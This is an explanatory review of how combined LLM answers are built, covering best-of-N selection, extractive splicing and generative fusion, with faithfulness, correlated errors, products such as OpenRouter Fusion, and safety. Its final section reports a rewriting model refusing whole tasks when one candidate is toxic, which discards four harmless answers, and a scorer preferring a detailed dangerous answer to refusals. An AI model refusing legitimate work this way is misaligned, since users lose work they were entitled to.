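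This evidence answers only part of the objection. The test weakened only one of the five models, Gemma3-27B, and the fusor already used that model's text least. Li and colleagues recommend sampling the best available model. Khairi and colleagues describe Command A as stronger than DeepSeek-V3 on these requests, but they did not include five candidates from Command A in this comparison. They also drew the original pool at a low temperature, which makes a model's samples vary less. If they drew the five DeepSeek answers at the same temperature, those answers may have been too similar for fusion to gain much. In the main experiments, which used a higher temperature, five candidates from Command A alone did produce a gain.

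The disagreement may also depend on the task. Khairi and colleagues read the Self-MoA warning as applying mainly to specialized work for which an expert model exists, whereas they tested open-ended requests. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) describes a test by OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored much lower than GPT-5.5 on its own, to a panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The panel's overall score on research tasks went from 66.0% to 65.9%, but it rose by 2.4 points on academic questions and fell by 2.7 on general knowledge. With 100 tasks spread over ten subjects, changes of that size could be chance, but they are consistent with the view that an extra model can help on some subjects and hurt on others.

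### How much of a fused answer is new

Khairi and colleagues traced the wording of 50 fused answers per language back to the candidates. A program found the longest runs of characters that each fused answer shared with each candidate. It credited every character to the candidate with the longest matching run around it, and marked ties as "multiple" and characters with no match as "unmatched".

Most of the fused text matched text in the candidates. When Command A fused its own candidates, the unmatched share was 5.8% in Arabic, 6.8% in English and 12.1% in Chinese. When it fused candidates from Aya, a much smaller model, the shares were 8.0%, 14.5% and 16.2%, so it still reused most of Aya's text rather than writing its own answers. By this measure, generative synthesis mostly copies from the candidates and adds new text to connect the copied parts.

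In one of their examples of such copying, several models were asked whether talking with the audience improves a comedian's performance. Qwen3 wrote that it can turn a standard stand-up show into a "more dynamic, engaging, and memorable experience." In the fused answer, this became a "dynamic, engaging, and personalized experience." The next lines contained Gemma3's heading "Improves Timing & Reactivity," a condensed version of Gemma3's explanation, and then a point about rhythm from Qwen3. A splicer limited to exact copies could not have made these small edits, which let the pieces read as one text.

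The fusor also drew on more of the pool than a selector does. On general requests, 42% to 48% of the fused text matched Command A's candidate, depending on the language, while Best-of-N took 52% to 77% of its text from that model. To check whether the fusor preferred its own writing, Khairi and colleagues removed Command A from the pool. Both methods then used DeepSeek-V3 most, which had previously come second, and the researchers concluded that the fusor had no bias toward itself. However, the reward model and Command A both come from Cohere, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

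Surface matching is a poor measure of meaning. If a candidate's sentence "The bridge can carry trucks." becomes "The bridge cannot carry trucks." in the fused answer, only three of the 31 characters are new, so over 90% of the sentence counts as copied although it now means the opposite. A matched fragment can also be attached to a different subject, as in the splicing error about Europa and Saturn. And the share of copied text does not show what the fusor left out, such as an exception in the sentence after the one it copied.

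The measure can understate or overstate copying. It counts a faithful paraphrase as unmatched. The procedure as described also sets no minimum length for a match, so common words and stock phrases can count as copied when the fusor would have written them anyway. This is a particular problem when Command A fuses its own candidates, because the same model tends to choose the same words. The low unmatched share is good evidence that the fusor stays close to the candidates' wording, but checking whether it preserves their claims requires comparing the claims themselves.

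### Products that combine answers this way

OpenRouter sells generative synthesis to developers under the name Fusion. According to OpenRouter, a panel of models with access to web search answers the request in parallel. An analyst model then compares the answers without merging them, and lists agreements, contradictions, gaps and points that only one model made. The model that the developer originally called writes the final answer from this analysis. OpenRouter estimates that this costs four to five times as much as a single answer with the default panel of three models. That panel now consists of the latest Claude Opus, GPT Sol and Gemini Pro models. OpenRouter's *Fusion* page gives June 13, 2026 as the release date.

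Developers can also run the process themselves. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a Fusion feature in vLLM Semantic Router, software that directs requests to different models. The operator chooses the panel and the judge, and a final model call writes the single answer. The software records which models took part, information that a hosted service may hide. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many model providers, offers early access to a similar feature.

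For consumers, Perplexity's Model Council sends a question to three models. Castellano's *What is Model Council?* explains that a synthesizer model then reviews the three outputs and writes one combined answer that shows where they agree and differ. Only subscribers on Perplexity's Max plans can use it. Microsoft uses the same name for an early-access feature of Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant. Microsoft describes an option that generates multiple reports for the same query, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the name does not guarantee a merged answer.

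Most of the evidence that these products improve answers comes from the companies that sell them. Thomas's figures are for DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. A judge model checks each answer against about 39 criteria and subtracts points for errors. The panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66.0%, compared with 60.4% for GPT-5.5, the best single model. Pulse 2.0's *OpenRouter Introduces Fusion To Combine Multiple AI Models* reports later figures from the company, with 69.0% for a panel of newer models and 65.3% for the best single one. The claimed lead fell from 5.6 points to 3.7 as the best single model improved.

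Thomas also reports that three cheaper models, which scored at most 42.0% alone, reached 63.8% together. The extra searching and the separate analysis step may explain as much of this gain as mixing the models does. The comparison doesn't include a single model given the same number of calls, so it can't separate these causes.

LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* claims a gain on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5 alone solved 9 of 21 tasks, while a fusion of three models with Fable 5 as the synthesizer solved 14. Fusion solved six tasks that Fable 5 alone had failed but missed one that Fable 5 alone had solved. If the two setups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. LiteLLM ran each setup only once and calls the result directional. Fusion raised the total cost by 36% and the median time per step from 6 seconds to 30,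 which LiteLLM considers too slow for many interactive uses.

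## Which method stays closer to what the candidates said?

Suppose that a user asks how many tablets of a certain medicine an adult may take in a day, and three candidates reply:

- Candidate A: "Up to 4 tablets a day, but not with kidney disease."
- Candidate B: "Up to 4 a day, with food."
- Candidate C: "Up to 8 a day."

A splicer that cuts at the commas could join the start of A to the end of B and output "Up to 4 tablets a day, with food." Every word comes from a candidate, but without A's exception, a reader with kidney disease gets no warning. Best-of-N would also lose the exception if it returned B or C.

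A model that rewrites the three answers could output "Adults can take 4 to 8 tablets a day." No candidate said this. Each gave an upper limit, and the rewrite combines these conflicting limits into a range. It permits a dose that two of the three candidates ruled out, and a reader could even mistake 4 tablets for the minimum.

Copying typically preserves a statement but loses the conditions around it, while rewriting can change the statement itself. However, splicing could also produce advice that no candidate gave, such as "Up to 8 a day, with food," and a rewrite can drop an exception as easily as a splice can. When candidates disagree, rewriting can make the disagreement explicit, as in "Two answers give a limit of 4 tablets and one gives 8." Splicing adds no new words, so it can only place the conflicting sentences one after another.

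### What goes wrong when the words are exact

The most detailed evidence on copied text comes from summarization. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, examined 1,600 summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles. Sixteen systems had each summarized the same 100 articles by picking sentences or shorter units. Two annotators compared each summary with its article, and they found at least one of five problems in 484 summaries, or 30.3%:

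| Problem | What happens | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "she" or "that" now points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect connection | A fragment or a word such as "but" attaches to the wrong neighbor and implies a false relation | 1.1% |
| Incomplete connection | A fragment or linking word lacks the text that completes it | 10.7% |
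| Other misleading selection | The chosen passages give a wrong impression | 4.9% |

One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of trash there, and that an Indian army team was going to collect some of it. One summary left out the sentences about trash, so its next sentence, beginning "That's why," seemed to mean that the team was going because most climbers fail. Another summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash," although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit.

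The missing kidney warning belongs in the last row of the table, which is the hardest to judge. Zhang and colleagues counted a summary there only if both annotators found it misleading, which was true of 79 summaries. Another 70 seemed misleading to only one annotator.

The total of 30.3% uses a broad definition of unfaithfulness that includes problems such as a dangling "she", which is confusing even though the article still supports the sentence. Only incorrect references and incorrect connections make a summary say something its article does not support, and together they affected at most 81 summaries, about 5%. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that the source did not support about 30% of abstractive summaries on the same collection of news. A later study, with a wider definition, found 42% of abstractive summaries unfaithful. Copying therefore stayed much closer to the source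 at the time, but the gap may be smaller now because those abstractive models were far weaker than current ones.

Splicing candidate answers is probably riskier than extracting from one article, because the fragments come from different contexts. All the text in these summaries came from a single document and kept its original order. The size of the pieces also mattered. The system that took an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, and the system that joined units shorter than a sentence had the most incorrect connections.

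Automatic checks often miss these errors because a program that compares one sentence at a time with the source will match every copied sentence. Of five existing measures that Zhang and colleagues tested, the best correlated at 0.37 with the annotators' judgments. Their own measure, designed for extractive summaries, reached 0.54 but still detected fewer than half of the incorrect references. They also wrote a program that replaced a misplaced pronoun or phrase with the correct name from the article, which repaired 16 of the 28 errors they tried it on.

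### How many of the candidates' points survive a rewrite

Wu and colleagues directly measured what happens to the content of candidate answers in generative synthesis. They used the 100 DRACO tasks but did not let the models search. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote one candidate answer per task.

Two synthesizers, both using Grok 4.6, then worked from the same three candidates. Standard Council, Wu and colleagues' system, uses two calls. The first writes notes, and the second writes the answer from the question and those notes, without receiving the candidates. Direct fusion uses a single call that receives the candidates and writes the answer. The judge model, DeepSeek Flash, scored each requirement from 0 to 4, and a score of 3 or more counted as meeting it.

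| Candidates that met the requirement | Number of requirements | Standard Council also met it | Direct fusion also met it | One candidate picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% | 67% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% | 33% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0% |

The last column is arithmetic, not a result from the study. A system that returns one of the three candidates at random has a one-in-three chance of returning the only one that met a given requirement. A good selector could do better, but it would still discard anything found only in the other two candidates. Rewriting therefore kept more of the rare points than random selection would, but it lost a few of the points that all the candidates agreed on. A splicer could in principle keep every point, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

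Standard Council lost many of the points that only one candidate made, even though the instructions for its notes ask for "useful unique contributions." Scoring errors may explain part of this loss. If the judge wrongly credited a single candidate with meeting a requirement, the synthesizer had nothing to preserve. Such mistakes are more likely to matter in the one-candidate row than where three answers received the same credit.

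Standard Council saves its notes, so a reader can sometimes see why a point disappeared. One task concerned insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. The GPT and Gemini candidates each scored 3 for ranking the insurers, while the combined answer scored 1. The notes show that the model excluded any ranking of two named insurers as "best" without a comparison of their policy wording. The Gemini and Claude candidates scored 4 on whether a budget of 15,000 euros was realistic, but the combined answer scored 1 because it kept returning to uncertainty about what the budget would cover. The combined answer's overall score was 57.4, slightly below the weakest candidate's 57.5. Leaving out the ranking was unfaithful to two candidates, although a user might reasonably prefer no ranking to a poorly supported one.

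The opposite happened in the task on New Zealand's steel market. The GPT candidate supplied yearly employment figures, and the Claude candidate proposed ways to estimate a statistic that had no official series. The rewrite combined the figures with the Claude candidate's caution about method, presenting them as estimates rather than an official extract. Neither candidate had done both. The combined answer scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for the best candidate.

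Across all tasks, Standard Council scored 70.98 and direct fusion 69.12. Claude Opus 5's own answers scored 70.52, so always returning Claude's candidate unchanged would have done about as well as either synthesizer. A perfect selector would have scored 72.35. No real system can match this reliably, because the perfect selector chooses after the judge has graded the answers and so also benefits from the judge's mistakes. Still, both synthesizers scored below it, so the rewritten answers' wider coverage of rare points did not lift them above the best whole candidates.

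The comparison between the two synthesizers is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Counting its notes, Standard Council wrote about three times as many tokens as direct fusion, and its final answers were 16% longer, which gives them more room to meet requirements. The main results also depend on one AI judge. A second judge scored 30 of the tasks and agreed with the first about which synthesizer was better on 22 of them.

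Another problem is that the service running Grok 4.6 returned two version labels. All the Standard Council answers had the same label, but only 68 of the 100 direct-fusion answers had it. On those 68 tasks, the result reversed, with direct fusion scoring 1.69 points higher. By subtraction, Standard Council won 29 of the other 32 tasks, with an average lead of about nine points. Its whole advantage therefore comes from tasks on which the two synthesizers may have used different versions of the model. Wu and colleagues caution that whether the underlying model changed can't be determined from the labels, and that isolating the effect of the notes would require a controlled experiment. The coverage figures pool all 100 tasks, so they may have the same problem. The steep fall in coverage from shared to unique points is more reliable because it appears with both synthesizers.

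Coverage also doesn't measure whether the output reflects how many candidates held each view. An answer that mentions limits of 4 and 8 tablets covers both, but it may not show that two of the three candidates gave 4. DeYoung and colleagues tested this kind of balance with film reviews by correlating the tone of each summary with the share of reviews that were positive. An extractive system that picked representative sentences reached a correlation of 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 of the best rewriting model trained for the task. GPT-4, a much stronger model, reached 0.90, above the 0.84 of human-written summaries, though DeYoung and colleagues note that its much longer summaries may have helped.

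### Tracing an answer back to its candidates

A reader can recover some of what a synthesizer lost by going back to the candidates. This is easy for an exact copy, because a program can search the candidates for the same words. A reader who traces "Up to 4 tablets a day" back to candidate A will see the kidney warning beside it. The sentence "Adults can take 4 to 8 tablets a day" matches no candidate, so the reader would have to compare it with all three. Text matching of the kind that Khairi and colleagues applied to Fusion-of-N would show only the wording that the sentence shares with the candidates.

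Worledge and colleagues measured how long this checking takes for answers based on web pages. They had 31 crowd workers evaluate answers to 480 questions, including medical questions and questions that require combining facts from several sources. The quoted, paraphrased and more freely worded versions of an answer all started from the same quotations. The workers timed themselves as they decided whether the cited passages supported every claim in a sentence.

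Rewording the quotations as paraphrases increased checking time by more than 40%. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote freely, with software finding citations afterward, took up to three times as long to check as quotations. Quotations were also more reliable. In a sample of 1,383 citations from quoted answers, three failed to support the text. Entailed answers, which can condense their sources but not add to them, had 23 such failures in 998 citations. The most common fault in the entailed answers was a claim more specific than its source.

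All three faulty quotations were taken out of context. One answer quoted an option from a multiple-choice question about property rights in India as if it were a fact. The exact match made the source easy to find, but the reader still had to read the surrounding text to notice the error.

Worledge and colleagues report that people found quotations less useful, with perceived usefulness rising by as much as 200% from plain source snippets to freely written answers. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave both directors' nationalities but never stated the conclusion, while the entailed answer began with "No." Another asked who played a character's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*. The quotation began "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role" and never named the actress, so the copied pronoun had nothing to refer to. Entailed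 answers were also shorter, averaging 33 words, compared with 57 for quoted ones.

Paraphrasing was a poor compromise on the medical questions and the questions that combined several facts, because paraphrased answers took longer to check than quoted ones but were rated about as useful. Answers were rated more useful only when the model could remove irrelevant material and draw conclusions, and doing so can also delete an exception or turn two limits into a range.

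These ratings measure how useful an answer seemed to people who often could not judge whether it was correct. Google Gemini's answers seemed about as useful as the entailed ones, but their citations fully supported only 15.0% of sentences. This test also traced sentences to web pages rather than to candidate answers. Finding a sentence in candidate A shows that A made the claim, but checking whether the claim is true still requires an outside source.

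### Changes of tone

A combined answer can preserve a claim and still change how much weight readers give it. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied this effect in Reddit Answers, a search feature that retrieves Reddit comments and writes one answer from them, with some quotations. They submitted each of 10,000 questions three times. The comments are written by people, not models, so the results apply only partly to combining model answers.

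Reddit Answers misrepresented discussions through its choice of comments, before it rewrote any of them. Within a discussion, it favored formal comments and was less likely to use those written as personal experience. Comments with a score of zero or below, which other users had tended to vote down, made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. An extractive synthesizer with the same preferences would also misrepresent the discussion, even though it would quote each comment exactly.

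The rewriting then removed most of the remaining signs of personal experience. Goyal and colleagues compared the answers to 1,000 questions with the comments those answers quoted. Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in the comments to 0.06% in the answers, and a formality score rose from 0.65 to 0.82 on a scale of 0 to 1. A comment such as "I stopped drinking coffee and slept better" might become "Cutting out coffee can improve sleep." The advice is similar, but the reader no longer knows that it rests on one person's experience. They also tested whether the quoted comments supported the claims in the answers. The results of their two checking methods differed too much to give a reliable rate, but both methods found claims that the comments didn't support.

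Candidate answers from models contain little personal testimony, so the loss of "I" matters less for them. Language that indicates the strength of the evidence, such as "one small trial found," matters more. The audit gives some reassurance here, since hedging words were 17% more common in the answers than in the comments and words expressing certainty were 14% less common. But word counts cannot show whether each hedge stayed with the claim it originally qualified.

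## Which method removes or adds more false statements?

Suppose the correct limit in the tablet example is 4 a day, so candidate C's limit of 8 is false. A synthesizer inherits this error if it repeats the 8, and removes it if it leaves the 8 out or corrects it. It can also add an error that no candidate made. For example, it might combine A's "4 tablets" and B's "with food" into "Take up to 4 tablets with each meal," which allows 12 tablets a day for someone who eats three meals.

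| Method | How it inherits an error | How it removes an error | How it introduces an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return one candidate | Picks a candidate that contains it | Picks a candidate without it | Cannot |
| Splice fragments | Keeps the false fragment | Drops the false fragment | Changes what a fragment refers to |
| Write a new answer | Repeats it | Omits or corrects it, even if every candidate made it | Misreads, merges or adds claims |

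Generation can remove errors that the other methods cannot, but it also has the most ways to add them, so only tests can show which effect is larger. Most tests report only the net result. For example, Fusion-of-N beat best-of-N by almost nine points on geography questions, but that lead does not show how many correct answers the fusor made wrong.

### Keeping rare details and excluding errors

A synthesizer usually has no way to look up the truth, so many designs rely on agreement among the candidates. Take a yes-or-no claim and three independent candidates, each wrong with probability 0.2. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them are wrong:

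3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. But if the three candidates always make their errors together, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

Suppose each candidate also makes one claim that the others don't mention, again false with probability 0.2. If the synthesizer keeps all three claims, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. If it keeps only claims that two candidates share, it drops all three, which removes an average of 0.6 false claims and 2.4 true ones. Returning one whole candidate keeps one of the three claims, with a 20% chance that it is false.

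There is therefore a trade-off between keeping rare details and excluding errors. A program that counts agreement cannot distinguish a real drug interaction that appears in only one candidate answer from a made-up one that appears in only one.

### Filtering claims by agreement

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, built a synthesizer around agreement. It samples 50 answers to a question from one model and then takes four steps:

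1. Split every answer into sentences, treating each sentence as one claim.
2. Group the sentences that have similar meanings.
3. Drop every group with fewer members than a threshold, Θ, and keep the longest sentence from each remaining group.
4. Give these sentences to the same model, which writes the final answer.

When the answer is a list, the system groups items with nearly the same spelling and outputs one item from each group it keeps. No model rewrites the result, so this version combines answers by extraction.

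The list version gives the clearest evidence because each item can be checked against a reference list. These are the results for ChatGPT on QAMPARI, a set of questions with many correct answers drawn from Wikipedia. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items found.

| Method | Average items listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, unfiltered | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
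| One answer, minus items that rarely recur in the other samples | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| The whole answer most consistent with the others | 9.0 | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Items from all 50 answers that pass a check against Wikipedia | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% |

Atomic Self-Consistency beat a single answer on both measures. Agreement accounted for much of its precision, since choosing the same number of groups at random gave a precision of only 11.9%. But the filter also discarded many correct items. The 50 answers together contained 40.1% of the items on the reference lists, about twice the share left after filtering. Lowering Θ keeps more of these items but also more wrong ones. The Wikipedia check had the same trade-off, perhaps because it was lenient. An item passed if any one of five retrieved passages supported it.

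For prose answers, the last step can undo the filtering. The prompt instructs the model to combine the relevant sentences, but also to "add any missing details." In one of the prompt's worked examples, the question is who played Nathan in a soap opera, and the sample answer names Nathan Purdee, whom none of the input sentences mention. A claim that the model adds at this stage has not gone through the agreement filter. The tests on prose mainly measured whether answers included the expected points, so we can't tell from them how many false statements this step added.

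### How often models make the same mistake

Filtering by agreement works only if false claims recur less often than true ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

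Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models should therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing answers.

Shared errors can be even more common in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because a majority vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones.

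*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows the effect of voting among unequal models, using all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15. On average, a trio's vote was ten points less accurate than its best member on a hard benchmark and two points less accurate on an easier mix.

Multiple-choice questions might exaggerate shared errors, since they offer only a few ways to be wrong. They can also hide shared ignorance, because one model in a large pool may guess the right option. Chen put the same 79 graduate-level science questions to models in both formats. With options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without options, every model failed the same ten questions (12.7%). In a separate test on competition mathematics, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems. The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer to the questions they all failed,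 but a selector would have had no correct answer to choose.

Chen also gives a simple model of such failures, in which every candidate is wrong on the same subset of questions and errors on the rest are independent. Suppose that every candidate is wrong on the same 10% of yes-or-no claims, and that each is wrong on one in nine of the others, which makes each wrong 20% of the time overall. The majority of three candidates is then wrong 13.1% of the time, compared with 10.4% if all errors were independent. Adding candidates cannot bring this error rate below 10%, whereas with fully independent errors it would push the rate toward zero.

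Repeated samples from one model are likely to share more errors than answers from different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for what N votes are worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent ones. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between samples of one strong model, and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. At 0.80, 50 samples would count as only 1.2 independent votes. Chen's models and tasks differ from those in Atomic Self-Consistency, where agreement clearly did help, so this figure is only a reason for caution about relying on sample size. Chen also found that combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average. Using different models therefore seems to help when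 none of them is much weaker than the rest.

### Correct answers from wrong candidates

Most of the evidence that a new answer can correct an error shared by every candidate comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

Jayalath and colleagues found such corrections on about 1% of problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Two small models, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, each made eight attempts at each problem and then wrote a new answer from their own attempts. Qwen's new answer differed from the majority vote on 4.8% of problems and was correct on 86.3% of those. Gemma's differed on 7.4% and was correct on 81.5% of those. Rewriting therefore replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one on at most 0.7% of problems for Qwen and 1.4% for Gemma.

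The Gemma figures are hard to reconcile, however. They imply that rewriting beat the vote by at least 4.6 points, but the reported accuracies, 75% and 74%, are only about one point apart. Differences between runs may explain part of this discrepancy. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 53% with both methods.

The gain might also come from giving the model one more try, with the earlier attempts contributing little. To test this, Jayalath and colleagues gave the Qwen synthesizer a single attempt to work from. It scored 80%, compared with 79% for the attempt itself. With eight attempts it scored 85%, while majority voting scored 81%. They concluded that the synthesizer may be reconciling information from several attempts. But their prompt left out the original problem, so the test does not show how well the model would have done by starting the problem over.

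Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-based Synthesizer*, make the same claim for a model that they trained to analyze candidates and write a new solution. They gave it five candidates from Llama3-8B for each MATH-500 problem and compared it with majority voting and with best-of-N, using a reward model trained for the task:

| Correct candidates among the five | Majority vote right | Best-of-N right | Trained synthesizer right |
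|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| One | 17 | 36 | 33 |
| Two | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| Three | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| Four | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Five | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All problems | 162 | 171 | 188 |

The synthesizer solved nine problems that every candidate got wrong, but it gained more over voting on problems with only one correct candidate, where it solved 16 more. Best-of-N did slightly better than the synthesizer on those problems, but it chose wrong answers on some problems that three or four candidates had solved. Training may partly explain the nine solutions. The synthesizer started as the same Llama3-8B model that wrote the candidates and was then trained on solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, so it may simply have become better at mathematics.

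Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, ran the comparison that both of these studies lack. The same small Qwen model either read four candidates before answering or solved the problem afresh without them. The test used 60 problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions and grouped the candidate sets by how many were correct:

| Correct candidates among the four | New answer from the candidates | Fresh attempt | Most common answer |
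|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four candidates were wrong, the synthesizer still recovered the correct answer 15.5% of the time, but a fresh attempt did so almost twice as often. A correct answer from wrong candidates is therefore not proof that the model combined their good parts. It may have solved the problem itself, and reading the candidates may have made that harder. (The 15.5% is a share of the sets in which every candidate was wrong, whereas Jayalath and colleagues' 1% is a share of all problems.)

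Most of the synthesizer's errors on these sets were inherited from the candidates. Of its wrong answers, 84.5% on one competition and 89.2% on the other matched a candidate's answer. No candidate had given the remaining 15.5% and 10.8%. Fresh attempts, made without seeing the candidates, also matched their wrong answers 37.1% and 50.6% of the time. This is further evidence that one model tends to repeat its mistakes.

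Writing a new answer did far better than counting votes when only one candidate was correct, but voting scored higher when two or more were, though that difference could be chance. Farmanfarmaian also built an artificial task in which the answer was the sum of two values, each given by a different wrong candidate. The model solved 76.7% of these problems with the candidates and none without them, so it can combine partial information when the candidates supply what it needs.

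These results come from one four-billion-parameter model with no special training for synthesis, and Farmanfarmaian cut each candidate off at its first answer. Larger or specially trained synthesizers may handle wrong candidates better.

### Errors that the synthesizer adds

A weak synthesizer can make good candidates worse. Before Zhang and colleagues trained it for the task, Llama3-8B rewrote GPT-4o's answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 87.3% right, while a single GPT-4o answer was right 91.4% of the time. Llama3-8B must have introduced more wrong answers than it corrected. After training, it reached 93.0%, just above the 92.4% for majority voting.

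For long answers, no published study appears to count the false statements a model introduces when it fuses several candidates. Such a study would have to split the output into claims, find those that no candidate supports, and check them against outside sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that could do part of this. It compares each model call's input with its output, and checks verbatim passages separately from paraphrases and summaries.

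The closest available count comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which tested a process that splits biographies into claims and has Llama-3-8B merge the claims that pass a check back into text. If both steps were perfectly faithful, every claim in the resulting text would be factual, but the measured rates were 94.4% for text originally from Mistral and 92.7% for text originally from Llama 2. In a sample of 20 faulty texts, merging had introduced the error in five. The paper calls such errors relatively rare, but 20 texts are too few for a reliable rate, and merging checked claims is easier than reconciling candidate answers that contradict one another.

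A synthesizer can also make a false claim by attaching a true one to the wrong thing, as the splicer did with Europa and Saturn. *Phantom Merge* (2026) defines this error for software agents that compare several options and recommend one. The definition also covers turning the user's requirement into a fact, which splicing alone would not do. If a user asks for a painkiller that is safe in pregnancy, the model may state that the drug it recommends is safe, although none of the evidence supports that.

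A model can introduce an error even when restating a single number. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that queries Chicago crime records and uses a model to state the result in plain English. One query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer gave 2,158,806. Among 849 answers that should have reported a single number of at least 1,000, only 47% repeated it exactly. That rate varied widely between runs, so it is weak evidence about other systems, and the model had only one source to restate. But a program that copied the number into the answer could not have changed its digits.

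## Does harmful text in one candidate reach the final answer?

Collecting more answers raises the chance that at least one of them is unsafe. If each of five candidates is unsafe with probability 1%, and they are independent, that chance is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049

or 4.9%. With 50 candidates it is 39.5%. Real candidates are not independent, because a request that draws an unsafe answer once is likely to do so again. In the extreme case, the five candidates are always unsafe together, and the chance stays at 1%, but then the pool contains no safe answer to fall back on.

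The risk to the user depends on c, the share of affected pools from which unsafe material reaches the output. With five independent candidates the risk is 0.049c, compared with 0.01 for a single answer. Combining five candidates is therefore safer than asking once only if c is below about 0.2, which means the synthesizer must keep unsafe material out more than about four times in five. Picking a candidate at random carries the same risk as a single answer, and a synthesizer that preserves every contribution is almost five times as risky.

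### Selecting and splicing

Best-of-N removes an unsafe passage by discarding the whole candidate that contains it, unless that candidate scores highest. A scorer that mainly rewards helpfulness might rate one detailed answer to a dangerous question above four short refusals. A larger pool can make such a choice more likely because of over-optimization. *Safety Game* (2025) describes a selector that maximizes helpfulness under a safety cap and always has a safe fallback answer.

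A splicer can drop one unsafe sentence and keep the rest of its candidate. If it keeps the sentence, the text reaches the output unchanged, so a filter that can detect it in the candidate can also detect it in the output, and a text search will show which model wrote it. Filtering and tracing work less well when the splicer cuts up a passage that is recognizable only as a whole. Cutting can also separate a hazardous instruction from its warning.

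Splicing can also create harm from harmless fragments. For example, in response to a question about a criminal trial, one candidate might mention that the anonymous witness runs the only bakery in a certain village, while another, describing the village, mentions that Maria Lind runs its bakery. Neither candidate identifies the witness, but the two sentences together do. A generative synthesizer can also combine these facts, and it might even name the witness explicitly. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it never joins two candidates.

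Checking each fragment separately would not catch this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar point about AI agents. The proof uses two agents, α₁ and α₂, and two partners, β₁ and β₂. The pairs α₁ with β₂ and α₂ with β₁ are safe, but α₁ with β₁ and α₂ with β₂ are unsafe. If every agent with a safe pairing is approved, the approved list includes both α₁ and β₁, which are unsafe together. The proof concerns agents and programs, but the reasoning also applies to text when the danger comes from combining fragments.

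### What a rewriting model may do with an unsafe passage

A search of preprints found no study that gave the same unsafe candidates to an extractive and a generative synthesizer and compared the outputs. Research on related tasks shows what a model may do when it has to rewrite unsafe text.

A synthesizer may refuse to produce an answer if one candidate contains harmful text. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes asking a model to rewrite toxic texts without the toxicity. The researchers chose GPT-4o mini because it refused less often than GPT-4o, but it still refused some texts, which they removed from the collection. If a synthesizer reacted this way to one harmful candidate out of five, the user would also lose the four harmless answers.

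The model may also soften the passage. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a small Llama model rewrote toxic output under guidance, and only a small share of the results remained toxic. Softening the wording can remove much of an insult's toxicity, but a polite paraphrase of a working recipe for a poison is just as dangerous as the original because it contains the same facts. *LLM in the Loop* notes that some toxic texts cannot be detoxified without changing their meaning, so a synthesizer must sometimes choose between faithfulness and safety.

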